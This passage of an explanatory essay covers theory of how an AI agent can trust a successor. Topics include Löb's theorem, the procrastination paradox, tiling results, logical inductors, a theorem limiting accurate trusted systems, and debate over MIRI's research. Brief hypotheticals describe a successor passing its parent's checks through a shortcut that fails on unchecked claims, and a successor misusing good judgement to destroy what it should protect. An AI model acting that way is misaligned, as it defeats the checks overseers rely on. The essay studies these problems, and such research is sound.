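1. The child takes over one step from now. It will act only if S proves that the file will be safe for κ steps after that.
2. By the axiom, the parent can infer that the file will be safe for κ − 1 steps after the child takes over.
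3. Installing the child takes one step and doesn't touch the file, so the file will be safe for κ steps from now. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
4. This meets the parent's own standard, so it can install the child. The child can later approve its own successor in the same way, using the same theory.

The axiom is harmless, although it may look like a version of the one Löb's theorem forbids. When κ is 0, the axiom is vacuously true, so all the theorems of S are true for κ = 0. If they are all true for κ = n, then the axiom holds for κ = n + 1, and so all the theorems are true for n + 1 as well. By induction, they are true for every whole number κ, so the file is safe for any number of steps.

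One drawback is that each system has to discount what others have proved, even though they use the same theory. The method works for keeping a file safe, because any failure would happen at some definite step, but it works much less well for goals that an agent may achieve at any time.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty in 2013 with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually and doesn't care when. Each day it considers leaving the job to tomorrow's version, which will press the button unless it has a proof that a later version will. If today's agent trusts such proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. The Löbian obstacle therefore blocks some reasoning that is mistaken. Under parametric polymorphism, the agent would have to prove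 that the button will be pressed within κ steps. Since κ could be 0, it would have to press the button immediately, even if waiting would be better.

The obstacle also affects general theories of knowledge. Löb's theorem applies to any agent that can refer to its own beliefs, draws consequences from what it knows, knows what it knows and knows every theorem of its own logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model agents, therefore become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences. The paper offers two logics that avoid the problem. Any such logic has to give up something the standard ones allow, so a designer has to decide which kind of self-knowledge an agent can do without.

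### Choosing a successor without a proof

Most decisions don't require proof that everything will go well. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not prove that the properties of such agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that choose the option with the highest expected value by their own judgement.

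Suppose one of two disks will fail tonight, and the parent considers each equally likely to fail. It can save a file by moving it to the disk that will survive. If the parent chooses now, it has a 50% chance of success. A successor could first run a long calculation that identifies the right disk 90% of the time, and then choose. The parent should leave the choice to the successor, even though it can't predict which disk the successor will pick or prove that the choice will be right. It only needs to expect the successor to have the same goal and to use the result of the calculation sensibly.

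The example also shows that this requires the parent to be right about how the successor will choose. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, the 2025 theorem assumes that the agent starts with coherent probabilities and is logically omniscient. An omniscient parent would already know the result of any pure calculation, so the theorem doesn't cover a successor that is useful because it can think for longer.

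The same note considers a parent that makes small errors in predicting which option its future self will consider best. If the loss from those errors is at most ε, the theorem's conclusion weakens by ε, so no self-modification looks more than ε better than staying the same. This is encouraging because small errors don't grow into large ones within the argument. But the bound has to hold for all the available self-modifications at once, and ε has to shrink to zero as the agent learns for it to tile fully. The note says its argument doesn't guarantee this.

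### Which guarantees a successor inherits

The criteria discussed in earlier sections might give the parent better grounds for trust. For example, the parent can test the child's calibration by comparing the child's answers with its own on claims it can check. Suppose the child states 3,000 such claims with near certainty and is right every time. If these are a random sample of the claims the parent can check, the child's error rate on claims of that kind is probably below 0.1%.

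But the parent uses the child's judgement for claims that the parent can't check, and the sample doesn't include any of these. The child could use a shortcut that, like the earlier rule for recognizing primes, works on every problem the parent can check and fails on harder ones. To extend the child's record to the unchecked claims, the parent needs either a reason to think that the child's method still works on them or answers that arrive in time to reveal errors. The parent's own record helps even less, because the child may not reason as the parent does.

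Inexploitability is easier to establish because it can be proved. If the child runs the logical induction algorithm, the parent can show that the child meets the criterion by checking its code, without checking any of its beliefs. A more capable child can withstand a larger class of traders and still meet the parent's criterion, because the larger class includes every trader in the parent's smaller one.

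This is of limited use to the parent, because the criterion guarantees nothing by any given date and gives no rule for when to prefer the child's opinion to the parent's own. Two logical inductors with the same axioms eventually agree about every theorem, but they can settle on different probabilities for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. They also come to agree on any list of theorems that a fast program can write out, but the parent will do well on such lists by itself in the long run. It needs the child for patterns that it can't detect, and the criterion gives it no way to tell a real pattern from a mistake.

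A logical inductor has some reason to trust a child that runs the same program on better hardware. Suppose the child's computer is twice as fast as the parent's and the child has the same source of theorems. The child's beliefs on day n are then the ones the parent would have reached on day 2n, so the self-trust theorem applies to them. To extend this result to a child with a different algorithm, someone would have to show when one program can trust another that reaches its beliefs differently.

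These criteria don't cover the successor's goals. A child could judge very well which disk will fail and use that judgement to destroy the file. The parent would have to verify the child's goals separately, and describing goals precisely raises problems that Soares and Fallenstein treat as another part of their agenda.

Demski is now working on the missing account of when one reasoner should trust another. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page from a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, describes a model of when one logical inductor, representing humanity's scientific and philosophical progress, should trust a second, representing the progress of AI. The page describes this as an attempt to get closer to what happens in leading AI companies, but reports no theorem. Demski has also published *Communication & Trust*, which he describes in *understanding trust project update* as an incremental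 improvement on the earlier results.

### A trusted system that never errs

Some limits on trust would remain even if the successor never made a mistake. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove one for systems that either answer a question or abstain. They use these definitions:

- a system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer;
- a group of people trusts a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate;
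- a system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

The paper proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning in these senses. This holds whatever people's reason for trusting the system, whether a proof that it is accurate, years of testing or something else.

The proof is simplest for a system A that always halts and uses no randomness. A's task is to determine whether programs halt. We can write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A outputs that G halts, G loops forever; otherwise, G halts.

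1. If A answered that G halts, G would loop forever and A would be wrong. So if A is accurate, it never gives this answer.
2. G therefore stops.
3. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow these steps and so prove that G halts.
4. A can't give the right answer about G, although the people who trust A can.

A more careful version covers systems that use randomness or may run forever. In this version, G receives another program P and a purported record of A judging P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that P always halts, G runs P on the same input and returns a different output. Otherwise, G returns 0. If A ever approved G, someone could give G its own code and the record of that approval, and G's output would have to differ from itself.

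The argument has the same structure as the chain of theories. T₁ adds to T₀ the assumption that T₀'s proofs can be trusted, and can then prove things that T₀ can't. Likewise, the people who trust A can solve a problem that A can't, because they make an assumption that A doesn't.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether a program ever enters a state that someone has defined as harmful. They also give a version with a time limit. For any limit t, some program will not halt within t steps, and people who trust A can easily prove this, but A must answer "don't know" unless A itself runs for nearly t steps. With more time, A can run the program for t steps and see that it hasn't halted, so its disadvantage in this version is speed.

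The problem remains even if A is allowed some error. In another theorem, A may answer "halts" with some probability p, as long as the program's true probability of halting is within 0.25 of p. A similar condition applies when A answers "does not halt". For any such A that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 99% but on which A always abstains. Panigrahy and Sharan call their condition calibration, but it is much stricter than the ordinary calibration discussed earlier. It applies to every program about which A ever gives an answer, whereas ordinary calibration only requires the right frequencies over a list.

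Under the theorem's definition of human-level reasoning, a system fails if it misses a single problem that someone can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system that fails this standard could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The problem it must miss is also unusual, since it is about the system itself. Designers could train a new version A′ to recognize that G halts, but the same construction would then give a program that A′ can't handle.

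The comparison between people and the system is also uneven, because the people assume that A is accurate and A does not. A could prove that *if* A is accurate, then G halts, and without their assumption the people have proved no more than that. If A assumed its own accuracy, it would face the same kind of difficulty as a theory that includes its own soundness as an axiom. The result therefore doesn't show that people reason better than machines. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish it from the arguments of J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who claimed that people can see mathematical truths that no machine can prove.

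Trust in this sense is also stronger than people usually need. A person who is only 99% sure that A is accurate has not proved that G halts, but she can still rely on A for most purposes.

The theorem limits self-improvement only modestly. If the parent takes the place of the people in the theorem, a parent that assumes its child never errs can settle at least one question that an accurate child can't. The child therefore can't surpass such a parent on every question, though it may do so on every question that anyone cares about. If the parent uses a trusted checker to screen successors for harmful behavior, the checker will have to abstain on some harmless program, but the parent can choose a different one. Passing over a harmless program is a small loss compared with approving a harmful successor, which an accurate checker would never do.

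### Do these models matter for systems that aren't theorem provers?

Before deciding on a grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess some of its papers. Several doubted the work was relevant to the systems people would build. One expected future agents to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic when it helps but don't base everything on proofs. Another thought self-reference would probably cause no serious trouble for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from experience, as people do.

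Soares agreed with much of this. He said that people more or less trust themselves most of the time, and that MIRI wanted to understand formally how that trust could work. Logic was simply the best available language for precise claims about what programs do. But he did not accept that heuristics make the problem irrelevant. A heuristic that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work very well either. Self-referential constructions also apply to programs that never prove anything, as the program G shows.

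Later results partly support both sides. Logical inductors can trust their own later beliefs, so the Löbian obstacle looks much less like a barrier to self-improvement in general. But a reasoner that uses heuristics instead of proofs still has to decide when to trust a different program.

Some reviewers also thought there were easier ways around the obstacle. A designer could add enough axioms for a large finite number of generations, or allow a system to replace only certain parts of itself, as long as the replacements kept some simple properties. Soares answered that MIRI had tried the modular approach and quickly found that it didn't help. He accepted that finite chains work in a sense, but said MIRI was not planning to run such systems. It was using the obstacle to look for a gap in the theory of reasoning, which a large finite number would hide without explaining. This is a good reason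 for a theorist to keep working on the problem, but it gives an engineer who needs only a hundred generations much less reason to worry.

### Testing, outside checks and gradual change

Another reviewer thought that people would probably have to train systems to reason well, and that the systems' reliability would ultimately be an empirical question. Soares and Fallenstein had argued in 2014 that testing is not enough. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit oscillated in the laboratory, but it probably would not work far from any computer.

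A careful tester could have discovered this by moving the circuit to another room. But a tester has to vary the right conditions, which is harder when the system is more inventive than she is. Tests can rule out many bad successors, but they give weaker grounds for trusting one in situations nobody thought to test.

Outside checks can also make trust unnecessary. Nobody has to trust Cole's judgment to accept his factors of 2^67 − 1, because anyone can multiply them. People could also check a successor's mathematical proofs for themselves, no matter how much smarter it was than they were. It would be harder for them to check a plan for running a war or the design of another successor.

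If people review each successor, the result no longer depends entirely on the first system's judgment. But the reviewers then have to decide whether to rely on something that is smarter than they are and whose behavior they can't fully predict. Demski includes this case in *Seeking Collaborators*, where he asks when one intelligence can trust another. He wants results about people trusting AI systems as well as AI systems trusting each other, and he wants to know when AI systems would leave human decisions alone.

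Gradual change might make the reviewers' task easier, since each version would differ only slightly from one they already understood. But small risks add up. If each of 1,000 changes has an independent 99.9% chance of preserving the properties that matter, the chance that all of them do is about 37%. If reviewers catch and undo nine out of ten harmful changes, that chance rises to about 90%. Gradual improvement is therefore much safer if reviewers can detect mistakes before later versions build on them, though this benefit shrinks if the versions soon become too complicated to compare.

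Designers could also keep an AI system's basic learning method fixed. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* suggests studying such systems, which could still become very powerful through what they learn. It might be easier to prove, or at least argue convincingly, that they will end up with desirable properties. Designers wouldn't have to approve a new learning method, but they would still need confidence in whatever the fixed one produces. The approach also works only if the system can't replace the method or build another system without it.

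### Theory for ideal reasoners or repairs for real ones

One of the foundation's reviewers objected that a guarantee of eventually excellent reasoning may have little to do with safety. A system can miss a pattern and still be safe if its probabilities reflect its ignorance, but one with a strong long-run guarantee can be dangerous if it acts when it is still wrongly certain. The reviewer preferred research on specific faults in existing methods. For example, Q-learning, a common way to train a system to choose actions, tends to overestimate how good its options are. A later version, double Q-learning, corrects this and performs better.

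A similar fault could affect a system choosing its successor. Suppose a parent evaluates 100 equally good candidates, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 points too high on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error. The parent can correct for this by evaluating the winner again with fresh evidence. This requires no theory of logical uncertainty and helps immediately.

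Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile, but thought that other machine learning researchers were already well placed to do it. He also agreed with the reviewers that people would probably not, by default, have a deep understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reason. He thought they disagreed because he expected it to be much harder than they did to make such systems safe without that understanding, and because he was more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of system people build first.
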